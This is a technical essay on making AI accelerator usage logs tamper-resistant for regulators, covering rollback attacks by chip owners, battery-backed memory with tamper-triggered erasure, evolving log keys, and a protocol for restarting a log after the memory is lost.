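# Battery-Backed Memory and Tamper Response for Protecting AI Chip Usage Logs

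## Why a usage log needs memory that cannot be turned back

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Large data centres install thousands of them. A usage log is the accelerator's own record of how much work it has done and when. An outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, reads the log and is called the verifier. The owner, who holds and operates the accelerator, may want to hide some of that work from the verifier.

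The log therefore has to stay trustworthy in the hands of the party it reports on. Much of the difficulty is that the device needs memory that shows which version of the record is the latest after power is lost and restored. One solution is a counter that keeps its value without power. Another, borrowed from the hardened devices in which banks keep cryptographic keys, is to hold the log's keys and counter only in memory that needs continuous power, behind a barrier whose sensors trigger erasure when someone breaks in.

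### What a log would record

Proposals differ in how much a usage log would record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a light version called compute accounting. Meters on the chip count clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and the chip signs the totals with its own private key, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the figures came from that chip. The proposal would also meter quantities such as memory transfers, traffic leaving the chip and use of the tensor cores, which multiply matrices.

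Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a heavier scheme in which each chip in a training cluster would occasionally log a snapshot of its share of the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for verifiers to inspect later. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip to control whether it runs, and suggests that these blocks could also produce an audit log of the computations they allow. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator from inside a secure enclosure.

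The usual reason for wanting secure usage logs is that rules on AI increasingly refer to quantities of computation. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. IFP, a US think tank that has called for a three-year research programme of about $30 million on such hardware, compares the present market to used cars before the odometer. But dishonest sellers wind odometers back, and a usage log needs protection against the same kind of tampering.

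### What accelerators have today

The H100 accelerator already has performance counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, which engineers use for debugging. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, report that a host computer with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress on-device counters, and that the H100 has no sealed logging. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development plus another 4 years for the chips to spread. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power draw from outside the chip.

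The measures that moved forward in late 2026 concern where chips are. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool so that the US Commerce Department can audit the hardware's identity and location. The tool also reports utilization, but it collects its data through a software agent that customers install on their own servers, not from a record sealed inside the chip. Nvidia first presented the service as opt-in.

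The Chip Security Act, a US bill that lawmakers were negotiating into the annual defence bill in November, is also about smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that calls for a way to verify whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden destination. Periodic on-site audits could satisfy it. Tamper-resistant usage logs remain proposals, and even the feasibility of tracking chips is disputed. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's staff called the tracking measures doable, while the chip industry's trade association had called them "potentially infeasible".

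### How an old copy defeats a signed log

Suppose that an accelerator writes one entry an hour, giving the number of operations it performed. The entries go to an ordinary drive that the owner controls, so the chip needs a way to notice changes. The standard way is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same one. The chip computes

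*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The latest fingerprint is the log head, and it commits to every entry so far. The chip signs it together with the entry number. If the owner now alters entry 250, the value *h*₂₅₀ changes and so does every value after it, and the signed head no longer fits.

Suppose the log has reached entry 900, and the owner copied the whole drive at entry 400. The owner now shuts the machine down, restores the old copy and switches the machine back on. The chip reads the 400 entries, recomputes the chain up to *h*₄₀₀ and compares the result with the signed head. They match, because the chip itself signed that head 500 hours earlier. The chip then writes a new entry 401, and the verifier later receives an unbroken log in which every signature is valid. If the entries have timestamps,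 they will show a three-week gap, but a chip switched off for three weeks would leave the same gap.

A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second performs 1.8 × 10^21 of them in those 500 hours, so hiding that much use on each of about 5,600 chips would conceal a training run at the EU's threshold.

A rollback restores an old but genuine copy of stored data so that later events disappear. In *Memoir*, a system for protecting the state of security-critical software, Parno, Lorch and colleagues distinguish rollback from the more familiar replay attack, in which someone resends an old message to a recipient that still has a record of earlier messages. A rollback returns the recipient's own memory to an earlier state. Encryption and longer keys don't prevent this, because the restored copy is genuine.

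Contact with the verifier limits what rollback can hide. If the verifier has received a signed copy of the counter and log head at entry 700 (a checkpoint), it can detect a rollback when the log later stops at entry 400, or runs past 700 with a different head at that entry. Rollback can still hide usage since the last checkpoint. That is very little for a chip that reports every hour, but up to a year of usage for one that works offline between annual inspections.

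### The nonvolatile counter and its limits

The usual remedy is a nonvolatile counter, a number that only goes up and keeps its value without power. Each time the chip writes an entry, it raises the counter by one and includes the new value in the signed state. When the chip starts up, it compares the counter with the value in the signed state. In the example, the owner has restored a copy that contains 400 but can't lower the counter from 900, so the chip stops and reports the mismatch.

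A power failure in the middle of this procedure can lock out an honest owner for good, as Parno and colleagues explain. If the counter has gone up to 901 but the matching state has not yet reached the drive, the newest state is numbered 900. Accepting a state that is one step behind would make rollback possible again, since the owner could cause such a failure on purpose and then feed in a different entry. Parno and colleagues' own system keeps a short summary of all past inputs in protected nonvolatile memory and allows only the same input to run again after a crash.

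Wear is the other constraint. Parno and colleagues expected the nonvolatile memory in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, to tolerate about 100,000 writes. One write a second would reach that limit in less than 28 hours, while the hourly log in the example would take more than 11 years. This suggests that wear rules out fine-grained counting but not infrequent logging. O'Gara and colleagues reach a similar compromise by saving the value to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor to supply the energy for a last save when the power fails.

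A large accelerator die usually has nowhere to store such a counter. Flash memory stores a bit as electric charge behind an insulating layer, and moving that charge takes far higher voltages than the small transistors of a leading-edge processor can withstand. Adding flash to the die also requires extra layers and manufacturing steps, which the processes used for the largest and fastest chips generally do not offer. Those processes do offer fuses, which a circuit can burn once and never restore. Fuses suit numbers that seldom change, such as the minimum firmware version a device will accept. O'Gara and colleagues judge burning one fuse per count practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence; the example log would use up 900 fuses in under six weeks. Rewritable nonvolatile memory therefore tends to sit in a separate chip on the circuit board, where an owner with a soldering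 iron can read it out and later write the old contents back.

### Powered memory behind a barrier

Static RAM (SRAM), by contrast, is made of ordinary transistors, and every processor has plenty of it. It keeps its contents as long as it has power. Instead of using a nonvolatile counter, designers can give a small piece of SRAM its own battery, surround it with a barrier full of sensors, and add a circuit that erases the memory when a sensor detects an intrusion. Hardware security modules (HSMs), which store cryptographic keys and use them on request without releasing them, combine these parts in the same way.

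In the example, the protected SRAM would hold the counter value 900, the head *h*₉₀₀ and the key that signs the log. If the owner restores the drive to entry 400, the values don't match and the chip stops as before. If the owner drains the battery instead, the counter and the signing key both disappear, and without the key the chip cannot add a 401st entry to the old copy. The log has then visibly ended, and only the verifier can start another, which gives it a chance to ask questions first. An owner can still destroy the current state of the log, but cannot hide the loss and can no longer pass off an earlier state as the current one.

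The design predates AI accelerators and goes back to IBM research projects that began in the 1980s with Abyss, which used tamper-responsive hardware against software piracy, and continued with a prototype called Citadel. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes the commercial result, the IBM 4758, which went on sale in August 1997. It was a plug-in card with a 66 MHz processor, 4 megabytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of flash and read-only memory. Only 8.5 kilobytes were battery-backed, but that was enough because the card could keep keys and fingerprints there and leave bulky encrypted data in flash or on the host computer's disk. An accelerator's log would divide the same way, with a few values behind the barrier and the entries outside it.

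The IBM 4758's designers chose battery-backed memory over flash because, as Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) state in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee enough power to erase flash. Erasing a few kilobytes of battery-backed SRAM is quick, and the 4758 did it in hardware because its designers thought software too slow and unreliable. Drilling, extreme temperatures, abnormal voltages and radiation all triggered the erasure. The same article lists protected counters among the applications that could run entirely inside the card without trusting the host.

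Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the card earned the first certificate at Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government standard for cryptographic devices. Devices certified at the top level are still rare. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in 2025, from two companies, and none was an accelerator.

### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

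Smith and Weingart call their battery-backed RAM "non-volatile", and product literature often does too. For a log the word hides a difference that matters, because the SRAM itself forgets as soon as its supply stops, while flash keeps its contents on a shelf for years with no battery at all. Three designs that use SRAM behave quite differently when something happens to the power:

| Event | Plain SRAM | Battery-backed SRAM | SRAM copied to nonvolatile memory as power fails |
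|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute power cut | Emptied | Kept | Copied out, then read back |
| Two months in a warehouse | Emptied | Kept while the battery lasts | Kept without a battery |
| Battery runs flat | Has no battery | Emptied | Needs only a brief charge, often from a capacitor |
| Someone opens the device while it is unplugged | Nothing left to protect | Sensors still work, and an alarm empties it | Sensors are dead unless a battery feeds them, and the copy is still there |

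Plain SRAM would be the cheapest option, and it prevents rollback because no earlier version of the log survives to be restored. But it also loses the current log whenever the power is cut. Data centres restart machines for repairs and updates, so the verifier would regularly see lost logs and couldn't tell a deliberate loss from the rest. A battery preserves the log through these restarts, which makes a loss unusual enough to investigate.

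The third design avoids the losses but puts the state back into nonvolatile memory, so it again matters who can rewrite that memory. If it is a flash chip outside the barrier, the owner can save its contents at entry 400 and restore them at entry 900. The design also creates a new opportunity for attack during the fraction of a second when the state is being copied, and O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to expect power cuts timed for that moment.

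### The owner as attacker

A bank that buys an HSM wants to keep its secrets safe from an attacker who is usually someone other than the bank, whereas a usage log must be protected from the chip's own buyer. The nearest precedent is the software piracy problem that Abyss addressed, where the customer took the protected machine home.

Parno and colleagues assume an adversary who runs any software on the host, keeps old versions of everything in bulk storage, and can cut the power at any instant. The owner of an AI chip can do all of this. Parno and colleagues exclude attackers who physically read memory chips, but a usage log has to withstand physical attacks too, because the owner has the device in a private building for its whole working life and can heat, freeze, X-ray or dismantle it. An owner with thousands of identical units can also ruin a few for practice. O'Gara and colleagues note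 that the secure areas in existing processors were not meant to withstand an untrusted operator with no inspections, and they want protection against attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors".

How strong the barrier must be depends partly on what the owner has to lose. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who give up if tampering would leave traces, from overt ones, who do not mind getting caught. For checking past use, they think it is enough that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. Ansari likewise argues for evidence of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than a promise that no one can ever get in. Such evidence helps protect a log because a verifier can discount whatever a device reports after a known break-in, but this depends on someone discovering the break-in.

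Parno and colleagues also exclude denial of service, because an adversary could always turn the computer off. In their view, an attack that only stops the program gains nothing, but an owner with something to hide may gain a good deal from stopping a usage log. Draining the battery or deliberately setting off the tamper alarm destroys the device's only proof of which state came last, and any entries since the last checkpoint can be lost with it.

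## Choosing what to keep in battery-backed memory

When the battery runs out, the owner must lose everything that could continue the old log. Those values make up the log state, and they fit in 80 bytes:

| Field | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Log key | 256 bits (32 bytes) | Authenticates the next entry |
| Log head | 256 bits (32 bytes) | Commits to every entry so far |
| Counter | 64 bits (8 bytes) | Gives the number of the latest entry |
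| Epoch number | 64 bits (8 bytes) | Identifies the current epoch, the stretch of log between a restart by the verifier and the next loss of the log state |

Only the log key is secret. The device reports the other three values whenever the verifier requests them, so they need protection against change but not against reading.

The head alone would identify the newest state, but the verifier can also use the counter to work out how many entries are missing from a shortened log. In *TrInc*, Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009) designed a small trusted device that numbers a computer's messages so that the computer cannot send two recipients different messages under the same number. They show that a device vouching for *n* messages needs at least log₂ *n* bits of memory. With fewer, it would have to repeat an internal state, and could then vouch for two different messages under one number. The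 900 entries in the earlier example need ten bits, and a 64-bit counter would last more than 580,000 years at a million entries a second.

The epoch number keeps entry 400 of one epoch from being mistaken for entry 400 of another. The chipmaker NXP's processors have a similar feature alongside a counter that a battery can keep powered. According to Embassy's *Struct Lpsmcmr*, a reference page for programmers, the counter's upper register includes 16 "era bits" that typically connect to fuses. Burning one fuse after each battery failure would keep the combined era and counter value from repeating, but for at most 16 failures, because each fuse can be burned only once.

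Other hardware security modules protect about as little data as the IBM 4758 does. Cryptech's open HSM design keeps only a master key of about 1,024 bits (128 bytes) in memory that a tamper circuit erases. That key encrypts a larger store of keys held elsewhere.

The log entries can stay on the owner's disk. An entry with an epoch number, an entry number, a time, an operation count and a 32-byte authentication tag takes 64 bytes. Even at one entry a second, the log grows by only about 2 gigabytes a year.

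### Adding an entry

Suppose the protected memory holds key *K*, head *h*, counter *c* and epoch number *N*, and the chip's meters deliver a new measurement *m*. The device then takes these steps:

1. Form the entry *e* = (*N*, *c* + 1, *m*).
2. Compute the new head *h*′ = *H*(*h* ‖ *e*).
3. Compute the tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *h*′). A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output nobody can produce or check without the key.
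4. Compute the next key *K*′ = *H*("next" ‖ *K*).
5. Put *e* and *t* in a small protected outbox, and write *K*′, *h*′, *c* + 1 and *N* into a spare copy of the log state.
6. Flip the one bit that marks which copy is current, then overwrite the old copy with the new values.
7. Hand *e* and *t* to the host computer, which writes them to disk.

The spare copy, which guards against interrupted writes, brings the log state to 160 bytes plus the marker bit. When the main supply fails, the battery preserves the SRAM's contents, but the circuit writing to it stops, perhaps with only half of a new head written. If the power fails before the marker bit flips, the device restarts in the old state, which is still intact; if it fails afterwards, the device restarts in the new state. In either case, the device first overwrites the other copy with the current one. This also removes the old key, which would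 otherwise remain in the spare copy and undo the benefit of step 4.

The device must send the entry to the host last. If it released entry 901 while its counter still stood at 900, the owner could cut the power then and get a second, different entry 901 after the restart. Levin and colleagues found a similar gap in their design, which saves each signed statement before raising the counter. Their device therefore discards any saved statement numbered above the counter every time it starts. The outbox needs the same check.

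Power cuts also make an hourly log a poor choice. An owner could run the chip for 59 minutes, cut the power before the entry is due, and repeat, without logging any of that work. SRAM does not wear out as flash does, so the device can log far more often. If it adds an entry every second, each power cut can hide at most about a second of work, which is much less than the time it takes to restart a server.

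### What changing the key protects

Step 4 limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Someone who breaks into the device at entry 900 and reads the current key can compute every later key by hashing, but cannot reverse the hash to recover the key for entry 400. Schneier and Kelsey introduced the idea in 1999. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) explains that the main burden is on the verifier, who must derive the keys one after another to reach the one for a given entry. A log with one entry a second requires about 32 million key updates a year, which an ordinary computer can do in about a minute. The verifier can also save the key at each checkpoint and start from there next time.

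A checkpoint already protects earlier entries from being altered, even by an attacker who has stolen every key. Changing the key therefore adds protection only for entries made since the last checkpoint, and it matters most for devices that rarely report.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) defines the property as a game. The attacker chooses a series of messages, and the logging system authenticates them. The attacker then receives the current key, the internal state and everything in storage, and wins by producing an altered or shortened log that the auditor accepts. The attacker always wins against KennyLoggings, an earlier system that gives every entry a new key and stores the tags unencrypted. The attacker deletes the latest entries and presents the tag of the last one that remains.

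The same attack works on the disk in the example. The tag on entry 400 stays genuine, so an owner who deletes entries 401 to 900 has a log that looks complete. Zhao and colleagues encrypt the stored tags and keep the current one in the computer's memory. A usage log allows a simpler defense while the device still works. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the device returns that number with its current counter and head, all under a new tag. The counter is 900, so the owner has to account for 500 missing entries. If the log state is gone, the device cannot give this response, and the tags on the disk cannot show where the log ended.

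A small secret is also easier to protect. KennyLoggings saves time by preparing about 3.2 megabytes of keys in advance. Zhao and colleagues consider this more exposed to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing. Their system needs 1.2 kilobytes on a 36-core machine because each core signs its own entries. One log per accelerator needs only one key at a time.

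Zhao and colleagues assume that nobody can recover an overwritten value. SRAM can retain traces of old contents, so hardware designers have to confirm this assumption by testing.

### A shared key or a signing key

With a MAC, the verifier needs the same key as the device. MACs are fast, and Levin and colleagues chose shared keys because they greatly reduced the computation needed for each statement. But anyone who holds the key can forge entries as well as check them. If a regulator accused a company of exceeding a limit, the company could claim that the regulator had forged the entries. A treaty with several inspecting states would make this worse, since each state could fabricate evidence against the owner. Levin and colleagues keep the shared key inside their trusted devices, which check a statement and return only yes or no. A verifier could likewise keep its copy in an HSM that checks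 tags but does not create them.

A signing key avoids the problem because anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the device can make one. At the start of each epoch, the device would generate a new key pair and use its long-term identity key to sign a certificate stating that the new public key belongs to this device for this epoch. The private key can also be 256 bits long, so it would fit in the log key's place.

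According to IBM's security policy for its 4758 card, such a certificate proves that whoever uses the certified key is either the named program on that untampered card or someone to whom the program gave the key. Trusting a certificate for an epoch therefore requires trusting the log software as much as the barrier around it.

Hashing a private key at every entry would also change the matching public key, and each new public key would need its own certificate. The device could instead replace the key pair at every checkpoint, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase that private key. IBM's later 4769 card uses such a chain for its device keys, with each key signing the certificate for the next, according to its security policy (IBM, 2021). Some signature schemes built for logs combine a series of signatures into one, but each entry still takes more computation than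 a hash.

For an accelerator, it seems best to authenticate each entry with a changing MAC key and sign only the checkpoints, using a key certified for the epoch. The signing key stays the same throughout the epoch and needs no spare copy, so it adds only 32 bytes, bringing the total to 192 bytes. An owner could then show a signed checkpoint to a court or another government, and the frequent entries would still take little computation.

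### When the disk falls behind

The host may crash after the device has moved on to entry 901 but before the entry reaches the disk. The device's state is intact, but the owner's log stops at 900. The verifier cannot distinguish this from the owner deleting the entry, and the device cannot remake the entry's tag because it has already erased the key.

Parno and colleagues' remedy of repeating the last input works when the host supplied that input and saved it beforehand. In a usage log, the input is a measurement from meters inside the chip, and a host asked to supply it again could give a smaller number.

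The outbox in step 5 is the right remedy. Levin and colleagues' device keeps its most recent statements, perhaps ten, in a queue that the host can read after a power failure. The host only has to write each statement to disk before it drops out of the queue. Ten 64-byte entries take 640 bytes. With the two copies of the log state, the total is 800 bytes, less than a tenth of the battery-backed memory on the 1997 IBM card.

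The device should keep each usage log entry until the host confirms that the entry has been saved. The host should force the write to disk before confirming, because an operating system may report a write as finished while the data is still in ordinary memory. The owner gains nothing from a false confirmation, because the head and counter already include the entry, which makes its absence detectable.

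If the host stops confirming, the outbox fills up. A log with one entry a second fills it within ten seconds. The device can then stop computing, but this allows a faulty disk to halt a training run. Alternatively, the device can drop the oldest entry and continue, but then the verifier cannot recompute the head past the gap. Storing the previous head beside each entry takes another 32 bytes and lets the verifier resume after the gap. If the entries also record operations as a running total, the verifier can still tell how much work the chip did during the gap, but not exactly when.

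### Why an old copy cannot pass as new

Levin and colleagues list four ways their device could attest to two different messages under the same number: a counter's value decreases, the cryptography fails, two counters share an identity, or two devices share an identity. For a usage log, two counters sharing an identity would mean two epochs with the same number. Whether the owner can cause any of these failures depends on which power supplies have failed.

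If the device stays powered throughout, restoring the disk to entry 400 does not affect the protected memory, and the device still reports a count of 900 when it replies to a fresh random number. This requires sound cryptography and a log state that changes only by adding entries. No command, debugging port or firmware update may set the counter or load a log head. If an update must clear the memory, the verifier should treat the clearing like any other loss of state.

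If the main supply fails and the battery lasts, the 900 is still in memory when the chip restarts. The device must then start from its own memory and use the disk only for comparison. It also needs the precautions against interrupted writes, because the owner can choose exactly when to cut the power. A dip in voltage may also damage the stored bits. If the device detects damage, it must report the state as lost, because repairing it from the disk would let the owner choose the restored values.

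Some hardware has a suitable counter but lacks the battery needed to keep the count when the power is off. In a question on NXP's support forum, *Value in Monotonic counter can be kept persistently after power down?*, JasonC007 reported that the counter in an i.MX 8M Mini processor seemed to reset whenever the power went off. NXP's support staff confirmed that the counter cannot keep its value without a backup supply.

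When both power supplies fail, losing the log key prevents anyone from extending the old copy of the log. This works only if the key disappears together with the counter and the verifier gives the next epoch a new number. If a designer stores the key in fuses and only the counter in battery-backed memory, draining the battery resets the counter to zero but leaves the key usable, so the device can sign a second history under the old numbers. Deriving the key from a permanent secret alone creates the same problem, so each epoch's key must include fresh randomness that the device keeps nowhere else.

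Above all, the log state must never leave the protected memory in a form that can be loaded back. Reporting the counter and head is harmless, since no command accepts them as input. An encrypted backup on the disk would let the owner roll back the log, even if only the device could decrypt it. The owner could save the backup at entry 400, drain the battery at entry 900 and let the device restore itself to entry 400. Designers used to HSMs may add such a backup out of habit, because a bank that loses its master key loses everything encrypted under it. Cryptech's board, for example, has a connection for devices that store a backup of the master key.

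A shared MAC key weakens this last premise, because the verifier holds a copy of the key from the start of the epoch. An owner who obtained that copy could rewrite the epoch's entries, except those already fixed by a checkpoint. The premise also depends on SRAM losing its contents when its power is cut, but SRAM may keep them for a while, especially when cold.

### Where the device identity key lives

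The device identity key lets the verifier identify which accelerator is requesting a log restart. An attacker who stole this key would not need to roll back the log. They could use a program on an ordinary computer to impersonate the accelerator, complete the restart and report an idle chip for years, while the real chip ran without a log.

IBM keeps this key with the other secrets. Each 4769 leaves the factory with a certified device key in battery-backed memory. According to IBM's installation manual (2021), removing battery power or setting off a tamper sensor, even by accident, erases the key and leaves the card permanently inoperable. IBM's security policy lists a dead battery and temperatures below about −38 °C or above about 90 °C among the triggers, so a badly handled shipment could destroy a card that nobody had attacked.

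IBM's researchers wanted a tamper alarm or battery failure to permanently end a card's ability to prove its identity. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* describes their goal as a device that stays secure for its whole lifetime, rather than only between resets performed by the customer's security officers. If a card can still prove its identity, no alarm has gone off and no battery has failed since it left the factory, so the verifier never has to decide whether to trust a device again after it has lost its memory.

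For an accelerator, this choice also makes deliberate erasure expensive. Suppose each chip costs $30,000, an hour of its time is worth $3, and, like IBM's card, it will not start without its identity key. An owner who drained the batteries of 5,600 chips to hide 500 hours of work on each would conceal $8.4 million of computing and destroy $168 million of hardware. That loss would deter an owner trying to avoid a fee, but perhaps not a state that wants a forbidden model.

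Honest owners would also lose money. If 0.5 percent of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators lost their state by accident each year, the owner would write off 500 of them annually, worth $15 million. The owner of a few HSMs can keep spares and look after the batteries. But a data centre operator would probably oppose any rule under which a failed coin cell worth a few dollars could destroy an accelerator.

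Keeping the identity key in fuses avoids these losses, as does deriving it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose random manufacturing differences the chip measures whenever it needs the key. With either method, a device whose battery has died can identify itself and ask for a new epoch. But the key also survives a tamper alarm, so an attacker can set off the alarm, let the device erase its log state, and then work on the chip in a laboratory with no sensors left to evade. A PUF leaves no stored key to read in an unpowered chip, which makes the attack harder than examining fuses under a microscope, but the attacker can switch the chip on again and study the circuit as it derives the key. An identity key of this kind can therefore show which chip is answering, but not that the device is unopened.

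A designer can also derive the identity key from two secrets, one in fuses and one in battery-backed memory. NXP's processors already support this. *Techniques for Crypto Key Management Using i.MX* (Case, 2016) describes a master secret in fuses and a separate 256-bit key register that a security violation resets immediately, without needing a clock signal. The chip's random number generator connects directly to the register, so software never needs to handle the register's value. NXP's *SNVS*, an overview of the module that contains the register, explains that a battery can keep this part of the chip running while the rest is off. Software can select either secret as the chip's master key, or a combination of the two, which NXP's *Secure Non-Volatile Storage Low-Power* defines as their XOR (1 for each bit where the two differ, 0 otherwise).

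If the battery-held half is random and has been erased, the fused half reveals nothing about the combined key, so an attacker who triggers the tamper response and then reads the fuses gains very little. Someone who recovers the contents of the SRAM, perhaps by freezing it, still needs the fuses. Hashing the two halves together would suit an accelerator better than XOR, because the device will need a new battery-held half after each state loss. With XOR, anyone who learned one combined key and its battery-held half could compute the fused half, which stays the same when the battery-held half is replaced.

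The NXP register suits the identity secret better than the log key. In NXP's example project *snvs_sw_zmk*, which turns on error checking for the register, changing the stored key counts as a violation and erases the key. That is fine for a secret that stays the same for years, but the log key changes with every entry, so it needs ordinary battery-backed SRAM.

When the battery dies, a device with a combined key loses its full identity but keeps the fused half. It can use a second key, derived from the fuses alone, to show the verifier which chip it probably is. The verifier can then have someone inspect the device before certifying a new combined key. This would keep the accelerator usable and still prevent a thief with only the fuse contents from taking over its identity. If the verifier instead certifies a new key remotely, based on the fused half, the combined key protects the identity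 no better than fuses alone. For expensive accelerators, the combined key looks like the best of these choices, provided that state losses are rare enough for someone to inspect the device after each one.

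## Restarting the log after the memory is lost

An accelerator whose battery has died starts up without its log key, counter or log head. It can still prove which chip it is, and the verifier still has the last checkpoint. The verifier uses that proof and the checkpoint to close the old epoch and open a new one, in an exchange called resynchronization.

### The exchange, message by message

Suppose the device lost its state at entry 900 of epoch 7, and the verifier's last checkpoint is for entry 700. The exchange then runs as follows:

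1. At power-on, the device tests its log state. SRAM comes up holding arbitrary bits, not zeros, so the state needs a check value, such as a hash, stored beside it. If the check fails, or a sensor has recorded an alarm, the device erases whatever remains and refuses metered work, meaning any work that the log should record.
2. The device generates a random number *r*, a new log key and a new key pair for signing checkpoints.
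3. It sends the verifier a request containing *r*, the new public key, the log key (encrypted so that only the verifier can read it), a hash of its firmware and the recorded cause of the loss. It signs all of this with its device identity key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the firmware hash with a list of approved versions. It looks up the last checkpoint and closes epoch 7, recording that the epoch ended at an unknown point after entry 700.
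5. The verifier stores the new public key under epoch 8. Only then does it return a signed reply with *r*, a hash of the whole request, the number 8 and the current time.
6. The device checks the reply against the verifier's public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware, and against its own pending request. It then writes a new log state with epoch 8 and counter 0, sends a first checkpoint and accepts work again.

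A request is roughly 250 bytes long. If part of the identity key was in the battery-backed memory, the device signs with the fallback key from its fuses, and someone inspects the chip before step 5. *RFC 9711*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard for signed statements about a device, already defines fields for software measurements, a timestamp and a boot count. A device that keeps its boot count only in battery-backed memory loses it along with the log.

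The recorded cause is the least reliable part of the request. If a tamper alarm erased the memory while the battery still worked, a small register outside the erased area can show which sensor fired. If the battery failed, nothing had power to record why, so the request will be the same whether the owner removed the battery or it wore out.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, start a log in much the same way. The untrusted machine sends its first key in a signed and encrypted message, and a trusted server returns a signed hash of that message. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also has the chip send a random number for an outside party to sign, but its chips start with an allowance of zero at every power-on. A battery-backed accelerator needs the verifier only after it loses its state, not after every reboot.

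The device can use its random number to check that the reply is new, but the verifier can't use that number to check that the request is new. An owner could interrupt a restart, keep the signed request, let the device complete a second restart, and submit the first request months later. The verifier would then close the running epoch and list the chip as waiting for a restart, even though the chip was still working. *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), an IETF draft standard, requires a random number that proves evidence is fresh to come from the party that relies on the evidence or checks it. The verifier should therefore send its own random number before step 3, for the device to include in the signed request.

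The owner also carries the messages and can hold the reply back. IETF's *RFC 9334*, which describes how one party can remotely check the state of another's device, warns that detecting dropped and reordered messages does not prevent delayed ones. The reply therefore proves only that the verifier signed the time at some point after the device sent its request and before the reply arrived. The device should measure that wait with its own clock, record the signed time and the wait in the first log entry, and request the time again if the wait was too long.

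If the reply goes missing and the device is still waiting, it can send the same request again, and the verifier should return the same reply without counting a second loss. Otherwise a bad connection would make an honest owner look like a cheat. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a similar problem with nonvolatile counters, where a crash at the wrong moment can lead to a false accusation of rollback.

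A new request from a device that never confirmed epoch 8 is harder to handle, because the verifier cannot tell whether the reply never arrived or the owner delivered it, used the chip and drained the battery. In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, a machine that gets no answer writes an "abnormal close" entry, so that nobody can delete a whole log and claim that it never began. A drained accelerator has nowhere to keep such an entry, so the verifier must treat epoch 8 as a real epoch from the moment it signs the reply.

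### How the exchange can break

If the device ever generated the same *r* twice, the owner could answer the second request with the saved reply to the first, and the device would open epoch 8 again without the verifier's knowledge. *Embedded Off-Switches* puts the chance that a 128-bit random number matches an earlier one at about 10^-25, even after trillions of licences, so a repeat would more likely come from a weak generator. A device with an empty memory is especially vulnerable because it has no saved seed or list of used numbers.

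Suppose an attacker could restrict the generator to a million possible values and had saved ten old replies. Each attempt would have a one-in-100,000 chance of a match, and at 30 seconds per attempt the attacker would need about five weeks. The hash of the request adds some protection because an old reply fits only if the new keys also repeat, but those keys come from the same generator. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends combining several independent sources of randomness, so that an attacker has to corrupt all of them.

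The verifier's records can also revert to an earlier state. Suppose the verifier opened epoch 8 this morning, and an administrator then restores last night's backup, in which epoch 7 is still current. If the device loses its state again, the verifier will issue the number 8 a second time. The owner then has two genuine logs for epoch 8 and can submit the one that shows the chip idle. The backup also lacks today's checkpoints, so the owner can shorten the log. *Chimera* (2026) describes the same failure in groups of servers that vote on decisions, where a server returned to an earlier state can vote a second time.

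The simplest precaution is to use the time of the restart, in seconds, as the epoch number. A restored database then can't issue an old number, though this doesn't recover the missing checkpoints. The verifier can also use a nonvolatile counter, which the accelerator lacks. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes systems that sign a hash of all their stored data together with the counter's current value. However, Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues note in *RR* that hardware makers deliberately limit such counters to one step every few milliseconds. A verifier with many devices would therefore have to cover a batch of checkpoints with each step.

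*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes between detecting a rollback and resisting one. A system that only detects a rollback may have to stop, while one that resists it recovers enough data to continue. Detection is enough for an accelerator, because the verifier can restart its log. The verifier itself must be able to resist rollbacks, because no device can restart its log while the verifier is stopped.

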